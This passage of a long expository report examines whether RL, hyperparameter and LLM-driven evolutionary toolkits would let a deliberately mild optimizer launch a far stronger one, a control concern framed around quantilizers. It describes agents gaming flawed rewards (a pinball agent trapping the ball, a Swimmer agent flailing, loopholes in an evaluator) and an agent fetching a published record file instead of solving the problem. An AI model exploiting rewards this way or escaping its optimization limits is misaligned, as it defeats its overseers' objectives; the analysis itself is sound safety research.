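Those 37 details would be a poor substitute for the invented 40 steps, because no common task needs all of them and many can be wrong without doing much harm. An Atari game needs about 22. The post cites experiments in which normalizing the advantages made little difference and clipping the value function may even have hurt. Other details are essential. When the post tested leaving out the division of pixel brightness by 255, the first update changed the policy so much that learning broke down. Such mistakes are hard for a beginner to diagnose because they rarely cause a crash. They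 produce a low score, which could also come from bad luck, a bad setting or a hard task. In terms of the six requirements for a launch, the library mainly saves the user diagnosis, along with some typing.

### What tuned defaults have changed

Libraries have made much of this history irrelevant to their users. *Stable Baselines3 Documentation* (2026), for a release from June 2026, states that the developers have tested the performance of every algorithm. A companion project, RL Baselines3 Zoo, stores tuned settings in configuration files. Adding "normalize: True" to one of them turns on a wrapper that handles four of the nine robot details. Newer algorithms also need less adjustment. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes one, DreamerV3, that reached top results on a wide range of benchmarks with a single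 set of hyperparameters.

The Stable-Baselines3 guide *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* says that PPO and similar algorithms normally need little tuning, but that users shouldn't expect the defaults to work in every environment. It recommends several runs with different seeds, and an automatic search for hyperparameters on any new problem.

The choice of library also matters. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, a 2025 comparison of five PPO libraries, reports average Breakout scores of 418 for Stable-Baselines3, 411 for CleanRL, 407 for OpenAI's Baselines, 20 for Tianshou and 2 for RLlib. The ICLR Blog Track post lists much higher published scores for Tianshou (about 400) and RLlib (201), so the low figures probably reflect settings as much as faulty algorithms. A user who happens to pick one of the three high-scoring libraries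 benefits from its developers' expertise without noticing, but someone who gets 2 points from RLlib has to work out why.

### The environment and the reward

In the script, "CartPole-v1" is the name of a program that somebody else wrote, with a reward already in it. For a new task, the user has to write their own program, with a function that starts an episode and another that takes an action and returns the next state, the reward, and whether the episode is over. Stable-Baselines3 has a tool that checks whether such a program runs and follows the expected format, but it can't check whether the reward describes what the user wants.

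The environment also has to be fast, because the library's algorithms sometimes need millions of interactions to learn anything useful. For this reason, most successes have come from games and simulations, although a grader of written answers can serve as the environment when the agent is a language model. Some mistakes in an environment are hard to trace. If a robot arm's actions range from 0 to 500 when the algorithm expects roughly −1 to 1, the agent may learn poorly without any visible error.

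Writing the reward is harder still. Suppose a robot hand should turn a cup by 180 degrees. A reward of 1 for a turned cup and 0 otherwise is accurate but nearly useless at first, because a hand that moves at random will almost never turn the cup and so gets almost no reward to learn from. Designers therefore add partial credit, for instance for keeping the fingers close to the cup. This practice, called reward shaping, creates loopholes, since the hand can collect that credit forever by hovering beside the cup. Stable-Baselines3's developers warn that a good reward often takes expert knowledge and several attempts. In a 2023 survey of people who work with reinforcement learning, 92% said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

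### Language models that write the reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which cites that survey, uses GPT-4 for the trial and error. The system gives the model a task description and the environment's source code with any existing reward removed. The model writes 16 reward functions in Python, and PPO trains an agent with each one that runs. A separate fitness function, such as whether the cup has turned, scores the trained agents. The model then receives the best reward and a summary of how each of its components changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Each search lasts five rounds, and the system runs five searches from scratch, so one task can take up to 400 training runs.

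Ma and colleagues report that Eureka beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. However, the 24 tasks behind the 83% include some where Eureka only matched the experts. Eureka also had an advantage because it could test hundreds of rewards against the same fitness function that decided the final ranking, although the experts benefited from PPO settings tuned for their rewards.

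Eureka's performance depended heavily on feedback. Without the summary of the reward's components, the average score on the nine tasks outside a benchmark for two-handed manipulation fell by 28.6%. Having a very capable model mattered less, since GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 but still matched or beat the experts on most of those tasks. The model also didn't have to write working code every time, because 16 attempts always included at least one that ran. This is the effect of retries described in the previous section, with a program detecting the failures.

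People still supplied the simulator, the fitness function, and a version of PPO with settings for each task. For the most impressive result, a simulated hand that spins a pen, they also divided the training into stages. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions and then to follow a sequence of them. An agent trained directly on spinning never completed a cycle.

Later systems have taken over several of these jobs. *Weights or Skills?*, a 2026 survey of robot learning, describes Eurekaverse, in which a language model writes a series of increasingly difficult obstacle courses. A robot trained on them learned parkour skills that carried over to a real machine. RoboGen automates more, generating tasks, scenes and training signals in simulation. *RF-Agent*, a reward-design system from 2026, uses tree search to find reward functions. Its opening instructions to the language model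 fit in a few sentences, and those of *MLREF* (2026), a method that reuses parts of earlier rewards, are nearly the same. Neither set explains how to design a good reward, so that knowledge comes from the language model and the results of training.

The fitness function was the most important human contribution to Eureka, and researchers have started to replace it as well. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) points out that writing such a function isn't necessarily easier than writing the reward. Its system for a racing game uses a model that can interpret video to compare the trained drivers and pick the best. LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), writes its own measures of success from a description of the task. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that plain descriptions can replace hand-written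 rewards altogether, and gives the example of robots that should work together efficiently without collisions. But that description doesn't specify how much collision risk to accept for more speed. The reward code has to include a number for that trade-off, and the user may never look at it.

### A system that builds the whole agent

Wei, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Agent²*, automated more of the process. Their system uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet and XuanCe, a reinforcement-learning library, and starts from a description of the task and the environment's code. In the first stage, the model rewrites what the agent observes, which actions it can take and how it earns reward. If the new code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. If it runs, the system trains an agent, summarizes the training logs for the model, and keeps the best version so far. In the second stage, the model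 chooses the algorithm, network and hyperparameters in a similar loop. Each stage takes three to five rounds, and everything ran on one workstation with a single graphics card.

On 12 combinations of simulated robot and algorithm, the system beat XuanCe's default settings in 11 and practically tied in the other. The most telling case is the TD3 algorithm on Humanoid, a walking robot, where XuanCe's defaults scored 548 because they didn't suit the task, and the system reached 5,426. Tianshou's published score was 5,190, so most of the gain came from fixing a bad configuration, the sort of problem that used to require an expert to diagnose.

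Other results are less impressive than the summary suggests. Wei and colleagues advertise improvements of up to 55%. That figure comes from TD3 on a four-legged robot, where the score rose from 3,854 to 5,981, but their benchmark table gives XuanCe's score on that task as 4,823, which would make the gain 24%. With another algorithm on the same robot, Tianshou beat the system 5,850 to 4,372. In a hard StarCraft II battle, the system raised the win rate only from 17% to 23%. Keeping the best of several runs also produces some improvement by luck, as one would expect from Henderson and colleagues' experiment with seeds.

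The claim that all this happens without human intervention applies only after the initial setup, because every test began with a working simulator in which people had already defined a reward. Wei and colleagues write that a language model could build these parts from scratch, but they chose to study improving existing ones.

### Whether a bad reward prevents a launch

If a language model can choose the algorithm, repair the settings and write the reward code, the user seems to be left only with choosing the objective. That is roughly true for someone who wants a useful agent in a simulation, and choosing well is still difficult. *SCALAR* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, lists designing rewards that guide learning without causing unintended behaviour among the field's significant challenges. But this difficulty does much less than it seems to stop a mild optimizer from launching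 a stronger one, because the third line of the script runs with any reward that returns a number.

Some bad rewards, such as the all-or-nothing reward for turning a cup, do stop an optimizer because an agent can't learn from them. The scale of the rewards can also prevent learning. When Henderson and colleagues multiplied the rewards on HalfCheetah by less than 0.01, the algorithm DDPG failed to learn. These failed launches waste computing time but do no other harm.

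Other bad rewards are easy to learn from but measure the wrong thing. In Carey's pinball game, the agent raised its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimizer works as well with such a reward as with a good one, and the training log shows the score going up, so a user who looks only at the log has no reason to stop. Henderson and colleagues found that a log can be misleading even when the reward is sound. On a task called Swimmer, an agent can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing. Proper swimming earns more, so the reward ranks the two correctly, but the learning curve of an agent stuck at 130 looks like success until someone watches the video.

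Tools like Eureka mostly eliminate the harmless failures by discarding rewards that don't train well and keeping those that raise the fitness score. If the fitness score is itself wrong, more search makes things worse, because the winning reward will be the one that best exploits the error. A mild version of this problem appeared in Eureka's own experiments, where Ma and colleagues used the system to teach a simulated humanoid to run, once with the usual fitness function and once with written comments from a person. The second runner was somewhat slower, but its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it. The fitness function had left out something people cared about, and the automatic search could not detect the omission.

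The difficulty of specifying a reward may not stop a mild optimizer from launching a powerful agent. A person has to translate vague wishes into code, but a mild optimizer may already have its utility function in code and can pass it to the library unchanged. The new agent would then pursue exactly the objective that the designers didn't trust enough to maximize. If a quantilizer foresees that the agent will chase the wrong goal, launching it may fall below the quantilizer's cut-off. This protection works only if the quantilizer can predict the failure, and training scores give little warning because they can rise even when the reward is wrong.

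The environment is a more serious obstacle, at least for agents that act in the world. Eurekaverse and RoboGen generate scenes inside physics simulators, which took experts years to build, and no comparable simulator exists for most of what an assistant does. To train an agent that books cheap train tickets, a system would need a simulated market with sellers, timetables and fraud checks. A language model could write a crude version in minutes, but the agent would learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation, and most of those exploits would fail on a real booking site.

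## Hyperparameter search with a very small language model

The automatic hyperparameter search that Stable-Baselines3's developers recommend is itself a narrow optimizer. It picks a value for each setting on a fixed list, such as the learning rate or the depth of a network, trains with those values, gets a score, and picks again. Researchers call this black-box search because the method uses only the settings and the resulting score, and needs no information about what a learning rate is. Hyperparameter search is therefore a good test of how far a library can replace skill. In 2026, several groups compared such libraries with language models on the same tasks.

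Fourteen settings with five values each give about 6 billion combinations, and trying them all would take 58,000 years at five minutes per training run. A search method therefore has to use a few hundred results to estimate which values are good.

### How CMA-ES and TPE choose settings

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws its candidates from a cloud in the space of settings. The cloud is a normal distribution with a mean m (its centre), a step size σ (its overall width) and a covariance matrix C (its shape). The search repeats five steps:

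1. Draw a batch of candidates x = m + σz, where z is a random vector with covariance C. With 14 settings, the usual batch is 11.
2. Train with each candidate and rank them by score.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the better half, in which the best candidate counts most.
4. Adjust the step size. If the mean keeps moving in the same direction, good settings are probably still some way off, and σ grows. If its moves cancel out, σ shrinks.
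5. Stretch C along the directions in which the better candidates lay.

The last step accounts for settings that work well only in combination. If deep networks score well only with a low learning rate, for example, the better candidates lie along a slanted line. The cloud tilts to match that line, so later candidates change depth and learning rate together.

TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) sorts past trials by score and splits them into a small good group and a large bad one. It fits a density to each group, l(x) for the good and g(x) for the bad, by placing a small bump at every trial in the group and adding the bumps up. TPE then draws a few dozen candidates from l and trains with the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x). A learning rate with a density of 0.3 among the good trials and 0.1 among the bad ones has a ratio of 3. A value that is equally common in both groups has a ratio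 of 1, so TPE usually doesn't choose it. Each new result changes the groups, and the process repeats.

Parts of these methods are mild in a single round but can compound into strong optimization over many. Keeping the better half of a batch, for example, resembles a quantilizer with q = 0.5, which can at most double the probability of any option. As with PPO's clipping, that limit applies only to a single round, so thirty rounds could multiply an option's probability by about a billion.

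Optuna, the hyperparameter library with millions of downloads a month, contains both methods. This script searches for a learning rate and a depth:

```
import optuna

def objective(trial):
    rate = trial.suggest_float("rate", 0.005, 0.2, log=True)
    depth = trial.suggest_int("depth", 4, 24)
    return train_and_score(rate, depth)

study = optuna.create_study(sampler=optuna.samplers.TPESampler())
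study.optimize(objective, n_trials=300)
```

It runs 300 trials and records the best. To switch to CMA-ES, the user replaces `TPESampler` with `CmaEsSampler`. Neither sampler requires the user to understand densities or covariance matrices. The user does have to supply the two ranges and the function `train_and_score`, which stands for a full training program and its final test.

### Karpathy's keep-if-better loop

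In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small project in which a language model agent runs the search. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent may not change it. The second is the training script, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains a person's written instructions to the agent.

The agent reads the training script, edits the code to try to improve it, and trains a small language model for five minutes. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen. Lower is better, and there is no target score at which the search ends.

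VentureBeat reported that one overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a second run, an agent tried about 700 changes over two days. Roughly 20 of them helped and also worked on larger models. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, although Karpathy had thought the code was already well tuned.

One user asked whether so many experiments would "spoil" the validation set, the held-out text used to compute the score. The concern is reasonable, because keeping every change that improves the score means keeping some that improved it by chance. The second run is somewhat reassuring, since changes that only fit the quirks of one test would be less likely to help larger models. The loop quickly became a packaged tool, and *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026)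 lists versions for the coding agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, among others.

### Nine methods on the same task

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) uses Karpathy's training script to compare optimization libraries with language models. A short program collected 14 adjustable constants from the script, including the network's depth, two batch sizes and four learning rates, and the researchers chose a range for each by hand. Every method started from Karpathy's own settings, which score about 0.991, and ran three times with different random seeds, for 24 hours each time on one graphics processor. Each trial trained a model of about 50 million parameters for five minutes. A trial that ran out of memory received a score of 100, far worse than any real result, to steer the search away from such settings.

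Four of the nine methods use no language model: TPE and CMA-ES from Optuna, random search, and SMAC, which predicts scores with a set of decision trees. Four others rely on a language model. In one, the model edits the code as in autoresearch, and in another it only picks values for the 14 settings. The other two are versions of LLAMBO, in which a language model predicts how well candidates would score. The ninth method, Centaur, combines a language model with CMA-ES. Ferreira and colleagues ran the language-model methods with Qwen3.5, an open model, in versions with 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, and tried larger commercial models on two of the methods. The 24 hours didn't include the language models' response time, which slightly favours the methods that use them.

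| Method | Mean best score | Standard deviation | Trials out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| 0.8B model editing code | 0.9910 | 0.0001 | 19% |
| 27B model editing code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| 0.8B model with CMA-ES | 0.9766 | 0.0008 | 13% |
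| 27B model with CMA-ES | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with CMA-ES | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |

On its own, the 0.8-billion-parameter model made almost no progress. A day of editing code left the score unchanged, and a day of choosing values for the 14 settings brought it to 0.9908. Random search did clearly better. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models available at the time, improved the code about as much as TPE improved the settings.

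Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the difference to trials running out of memory. CMA-ES and TPE soon concentrated on settings that fit in the processor's memory. With the two versions of LLAMBO, which used the 27-billion-parameter model, 48% and 61% of trials crashed, about as many as with random search. The researchers conclude that small and medium-sized language models lose track of earlier results. The 61% is weak evidence for this, because that version of LLAMBO doesn't show the model failed trials. Avoiding crashes also didn't ensure a good result. When the 27-billion-parameter model picked values for the 14 settings, only 1% of its trials ran out of memory, but it changed the settings so little between trials that it reached only 0.9904.

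### What the small model adds to CMA-ES

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes the settings for every trial. On about 30% of trials, the program shows the proposal to the language model, along with the mean, step size and covariance of CMA-ES's sampling distribution, the five best results so far and the last 20 trials. The model may replace the proposal, and the 0.8-billion-parameter model did so 95% of the time. CMA-ES then updates its distribution with the result, whether or not the model replaced its proposal.

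The pair's score of 0.9766 is 0.0002 better than TPE's. With three runs each and the spreads in the table, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0012, six times the difference. The pair's lead over CMA-ES alone is larger, at 0.0019, but its standard error is 0.0021. Without the small model, the library's CMA-ES achieved 87% of the pair's improvement over the starting settings, and the remaining 13% could be chance.

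In one Centaur run, Ferreira and colleagues found that the language model accounted for 32% of the trials and 25% of the new best scores, so its trials were slightly less productive than those of CMA-ES. When they gave the small model 80% of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9849.

Two results suggest that the small model may still help a little. The three Centaur runs varied much less than the three CMA-ES runs, which ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829. And when the small model made only 10% of the proposals, two runs averaged 0.9744, about two standard errors better than TPE. But 10% was the best of the five proportions tested, and CMA-ES alone reached nearly the same score in its best run. Replacing the model's changes with random ones would show whether its knowledge matters or whether CMA-ES benefits from any occasional change.

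A language model can have relevant knowledge. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and chose a form of attention that uses less memory. The trial set a new best score for that run. CMA-ES paired with Claude Opus 4.6 beat TPE by 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error, so a strong model probably helps.

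The library worked well here because people had already prepared the problem. Karpathy wrote the training script and the evaluator. Ferreira and colleagues chose the ranges, decided how to score a crash, and wrote the program that connected the language model to CMA-ES. Of the six requirements for a launch, Optuna supplied only the search algorithm. The experiment didn't test whether a 0.8-billion-parameter model could write even the short Optuna script above. Its results in editing code suggest it would struggle, and a larger commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, produced code that failed in 87–94% of trials. When it only had to pick values from the prepared ranges, Flash-Lite did about as well as the 0.8-billion-parameter model.

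Once somebody has prepared a search, a mild optimizer's lack of tuning skill offers little protection, because a system that can start the script gets most of what an expert in CMA-ES would get. The search can't leave the ranges that people set, though, and the worst it can do within them is waste a day of computing or fit the test text too closely. Lack of skill still matters when a system has to prepare a new problem, because the library doesn't include the training program or its evaluator.

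### Short searches favour the language model

Ferreira and colleagues gave each method roughly 300 trials or more. Later studies, many of them with newer models, allowed far fewer, and language models often won in those studies. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed only five attempts on each of 30 machine-learning projects. A score of 0 means no change from the starting settings, and 1 means matching a reference result from the original project. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407, random search −0.034 and TPE −0.113. The test is hard for TPE because five trials give it almost no data to fit. The score also counts the last attempt instead of the best one, which penalizes exploration, and the language models could read training logs that TPE never received. Gemma2-2B, a small model, again made almost no difference by itself, scoring −0.001.

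With 25 or 30 trials, language models still lead, but by less. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same five initial results and 25 more trials on each of 25 tuning tasks. An agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.554, against 0.361 for CMA-ES, 0.344 for TPE and 0.273 for random search. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compares an LLM-based tuner with Optuna's TPE on one language-model training task, with the same ranges and starting point. The LLM-based tuner reached 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial, while TPE's best result in 30 trials was 0.9808, on trial 22. In *Prior or Feedback?* (2026), a language model tuning neural networks that approximate physical equations beat TPE in five of six comparisons, using 20 trials to TPE's 25.

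This is probably because a language model has read about thousands of earlier training runs and can start near sensible values. Chen, Tan and colleagues tested this by hiding the names of the task and its settings, so that the agent saw only unlabeled numbers. Its average score on six practical tasks fell from 0.595 to 0.465.

A language model's apparent head start sometimes comes from a default configuration. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) examines a tuning system for tabular data whose early lead came entirely from a default that its developers had written in, and that the system scored before querying any language model. Even without the default, classical search caught up after 12 trials and was ahead by trial 40. This can't explain the result of Chen, Tan and colleagues, whose methods all had the same starting data, but it shows how easily a good default,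 which a library can ship, can be mistaken for a model's knowledge.

If the language model mainly contributes a good start, the search doesn't need it throughout. Chen, Tan and colleagues had an agent run the first trials, then switched to TuRBO, a numerical method that fits a statistical model to a small region around the best result. On four tasks this scored 0.570, about the same as using the agent throughout (0.569) and well above TuRBO alone (0.475). A system could therefore pay for a few suggestions from a strong model and use free software for the remaining trials.

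*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model agent that controls the search throughout with the help of an optimization library. The agent can ask the library for proposals, change the ranges during the search, or overrule the library. On three neural network tuning tasks, the agent with Claude Opus 4.8 made faster early progress than the standard library Ax, but Ax finished close behind. Replacing Opus with the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 made less difference on tuning tasks than on an abstract mathematical function with ten variables, where the settings had no meaning to exploit and results depended on how competently the agent used the library.

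Centaur's success doesn't carry over to every task. On one of the three tasks in the same experiments, it finished 15.6 points from the best known result, while Ax finished 3.0 away and a search that spread its trials evenly finished 12.5 away. Brunzema and colleagues had given Centaur the same strong model as their own agent. They suspect that it wastes early trials because CMA-ES has to warm up before Centaur uses the language model. An unsuitable search method can cancel out the benefit of a good model, and someone has to recognize when the method is unsuitable.

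### Improvements that aren't on the list

CMA-ES and TPE can only choose values for settings that someone has listed. This restriction helped in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, because nearly every combination that fitted in memory gave a working program, but it also ruled out any improvement that required new code.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, ran Karpathy's five-minute loop with both a language model and a statistical model. The language model suggests changes, the statistical model predicts which are worth a training run, and when progress stalls the language model adds new features to the search. From a starting score of 1.0069, where lower is better, the original loop stalled at 0.9767 after about 255 runs, while the combined system reached 0.9342. The most valuable single change, giving the network a table for remembering short sequences of text,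 lowered the score by 0.0275. That is almost twice the total improvement TPE found in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, and adjusting the 14 settings could not have produced this change. The statistical model also mattered, since another loop without one was still at about 0.956 after 875 experiments.

*A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the structure of an optimization algorithm and CMA-ES tunes its constants. On simple test functions, this worked better than having the language model choose both, in some cases by many orders of magnitude.

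TPE lost by the most in the study with the strongest models. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) kept Karpathy's script but had each search minimize one measure of efficiency, such as parameter count or memory use, while keeping the score below 1.05 bits per byte. Over nine such objectives with 100 experiments each, TPE came last with a rating of 1039, where a higher rating means winning more of the pairwise comparisons. A plain loop in which Claude Opus 5 made one change at a time and kept the improvements was rated 1688.

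TPE reduced the number of parameters from 50.3 million to 26.4 million, and the plain loop reduced it to 15.2 million. The difference was far greater for the memory the finished model needs for each request it is answering. The original program used 33,790 kibibytes, TPE reduced that to 17,790, and Claude Opus 5 rewrote the program until it needed 1 kibibyte.

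## Evolutionary search toolkits driven by language models

Because Karpathy's loop keeps a change only if it improves the score at once, it can miss an improvement that takes two changes if the first one alone makes the score worse. Evolutionary search keeps a population of many programs, including some mediocre ones, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a parent from the population, usually favouring high scores.
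2. Mutate the parent, or combine it with another one, to make a child.
3. Run the child and score it.
4. Add the child to the population, and drop weak members when the population is full.

CMA-ES belongs to the same family of methods, but it can only adjust numbers.

### Who designs the mutations

A popular test problem is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With DEAP, a Python library for evolutionary algorithms that predates today's language models, the user first decides how to represent a candidate, for example as a list of 78 numbers giving two coordinates and a radius for each circle. The user then picks or writes a function for each step of the algorithm, such as mutation, and DEAP runs the loop. The mutation function might add random noise to the numbers. Nearly every new candidate has overlapping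 circles if the noise is too large, and the search is slow if it is too small. Choosing a good representation and good functions takes some knowledge of both evolutionary algorithms and circle packing.

DEAP can also evolve programs, which it stores as trees built from functions that the user lists. A typical mutation replaces a random branch with another random branch, which usually makes the program worse. Newer toolkits give a language model the parent program's code and score, and the model suggests a change that a programmer might try, so the user no longer has to design mutations.

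### AlphaEvolve step by step

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the best-known system of this kind on 14 May 2025. The user writes a starting program and adds comments around the parts that the system may change. The program has to run, but functions that return constants are good enough. The user also writes a function called `evaluate`, which runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

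1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent from its database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background the user has supplied.
3. A language model replies with a list of passages to find and replace in the parent.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements and scores the child, if the user wishes starting with easy tests so that bad candidates use little computing time.
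5. It stores the child and its scores in the database.

The first version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones. To keep the population varied, the database divides programs into separate groups, called islands, and is designed to preserve good programs of different kinds.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method since 1969. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. AlphaEvolve improved with better language models, and it needed thousands of samples where FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system with small models, had needed millions.

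On many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for solutions, rather than the solutions themselves. It gave each program the best solution so far and a time limit (1,000 seconds, for example), then scored the program by how much it improved on that solution. Such a run produces another optimizer. Someone who starts AlphaEvolve with a crude program and a scoring function can end up with a specialized search algorithm that they couldn't have written and may not understand.

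### What the user has to provide

Six days after Google DeepMind's announcement, *OpenEvolve* (2025) presented a free reimplementation. The quick-start guide for OpenEvolve has one command to install it and another to run it, which looks like this when shortened:

```
python openevolve-run.py initial_program.py evaluator.py --config config.yaml --iterations 50
```

The three files are the starting program, the scoring function and the settings, such as which language model to use and the maximum population size. Following the guide also requires a key to a commercial language model, and Google offers one with a free tier.

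*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), another free toolkit, aims to use fewer samples. It favours parents that score well and have few children. A program's weight is its performance, mapped to between 0 and 1, times 1/(1 + number of children), so a program with four children gets a fifth of the weight of an equally good one with none. Before running new programs, it discards any that are nearly identical to existing ones. It also learns during the search which of several language models produces the biggest improvements. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result on the 26-circle problem with 150 samples.

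Google has since turned AlphaEvolve into a product. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, say that users need a starting program and an evaluator to begin. They also offer a packaged skill that lets coding agents such as Claude Code operate the service. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a run generates 100 programs by default and up to 100,000 on request. A user who doesn't name a language model gets the current default, which changed from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon on 26 October 2026. The same settings therefore start a stronger optimizer than they did before the change. This is a real example of the problem described for quantilizers, where a familiar action becomes more powerful while γ stays the same.

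The toolkit supplies one of the six requirements for a launch, the search algorithm, and the language model does part of another, diagnosis, since it receives the scores and any error messages. Google's service runs the language model, but users still run every candidate on their own machines. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* states that users also have to write the evaluator, because the right measure depends on each customer's business.

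### Scoring 26 circles

For the circles, the evaluator is short:

```
from itertools import combinations
from math import hypot

def evaluate(circles):               # a list of (x, y, r)
    if len(circles) != 26:
        return 0
    for x, y, r in circles:
        if not (r > 0 and r <= x <= 1 - r and r <= y <= 1 - r):
            return 0                 # sticks out of the square
    for (x1, y1, r1), (x2, y2, r2) in combinations(circles, 2):
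        if hypot(x1 - x2, y1 - y2) < r1 + r2:
            return 0                 # two circles overlap
    return sum(r for x, y, r in circles)
```

The function checks each circle against the walls and each of the 325 pairs for overlap, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. Every line is needed. For example, if the function didn't first check that there are 26 circles, a program could return a 10 × 10 grid of 100 circles with a radius of 0.05 and score 5, almost twice the record for 26.

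A grid also gives a baseline for legitimate solutions. Twenty-five circles with a radius of 0.1 fill the square in five rows of five and score 2.5. A small circle with a radius of 0.041 fits into one of the gaps, which brings the total to 2.541. The best result before AlphaEvolve was 2.634.

The evaluator takes little compute and is almost exact, so the search can work with a language model that is usually wrong. If a model produces a record-breaking program once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of getting at least one in 2,000 attempts is 86%. The evaluator identifies that program without human judgement, and the model doesn't have to predict which of its ideas is good.

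The remaining inexactness comes from rounding. In the best arrangements many circles touch, and a computer's rounding errors can make touching circles appear to overlap. OpenEvolve therefore tolerates errors of up to a millionth. A search will produce arrangements that are valid only within this tolerance, so researchers who want a strictly valid record have to shrink the circles slightly afterwards.

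### Small open models with many samples

In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small open model can replace the commercial ones. They built on OpenEvolve, enlarged its database from 70 programs to 10,000, and generated 512 new programs at each step. They used two models, with 8 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and ran each search three times. In some runs they also trained the model by reinforcement learning during the search, with the evaluator's score as the reward.

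| Search | Language model | Programs per run | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid and a small circle | none | none | 2.541 |
| Best known before AlphaEvolve | none | none | 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | undisclosed | 2.63586 |
| ShinkaEvolve | six commercial models | 150 | 2.63598 |
| ThetaEvolve | 8B | 51,200 | 2.63598 |
| ThetaEvolve | 1.5B | 307,200 | 2.249 |
| ThetaEvolve, with training | 1.5B | 102,400 | 2.523 |

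The 8-billion-parameter model beat AlphaEvolve even without training, and its average over three runs was also higher. Its best strictly valid arrangement set a new record, but by only 0.00000025 over ShinkaEvolve's, and the two arrangements look very similar. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never reached the score of the simple grid, even with six times as many programs.

This differs from the result for hyperparameter search, where CMA-ES got most of the improvement without help from a 0.8-billion-parameter model. CMA-ES generates its own candidates, but OpenEvolve gets every new idea from the language model, so the toolkit can't make up for a model that is too weak. More samples do help, since with OpenEvolve's own loop the 1.5-billion-parameter model's best score was 1.263 after 512 programs and 2.177 after 307,200. Training helped more, and the trained model made faster progress even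 on problems it hadn't trained on. A system that can start both a search and a training run can therefore offset some of its weakness, though not all of it in this case.

Wang and colleagues used up to eight A100 graphics processors, which is modest by the standards of AI research. A search of 204,800 programs with the smaller model took 5.4 hours on four cheaper processors. A second record, for a problem called the first autocorrelation inequality, came from a search that started from AlphaEvolve's best solution, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Starting from a weaker program, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 1.5068 (lower is better), which beats the human record of 1.5097 but not AlphaEvolve's 1.5032.

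Papers on other free toolkits report similar successes. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and got good results for the money with open models. Newer circle-packing results are harder to interpret because the answers are now online, where an agent could download them instead of finding them itself. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes an agent that can search the web while it evolves programs, and one of its searches was for the exact file containing ThetaEvolve's record solution.

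### Whether the evolution matters

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second asks for a batch of 20 programs and picks three at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score. It then shows the model these three with their scores, asks for another batch, and so on for ten rounds.

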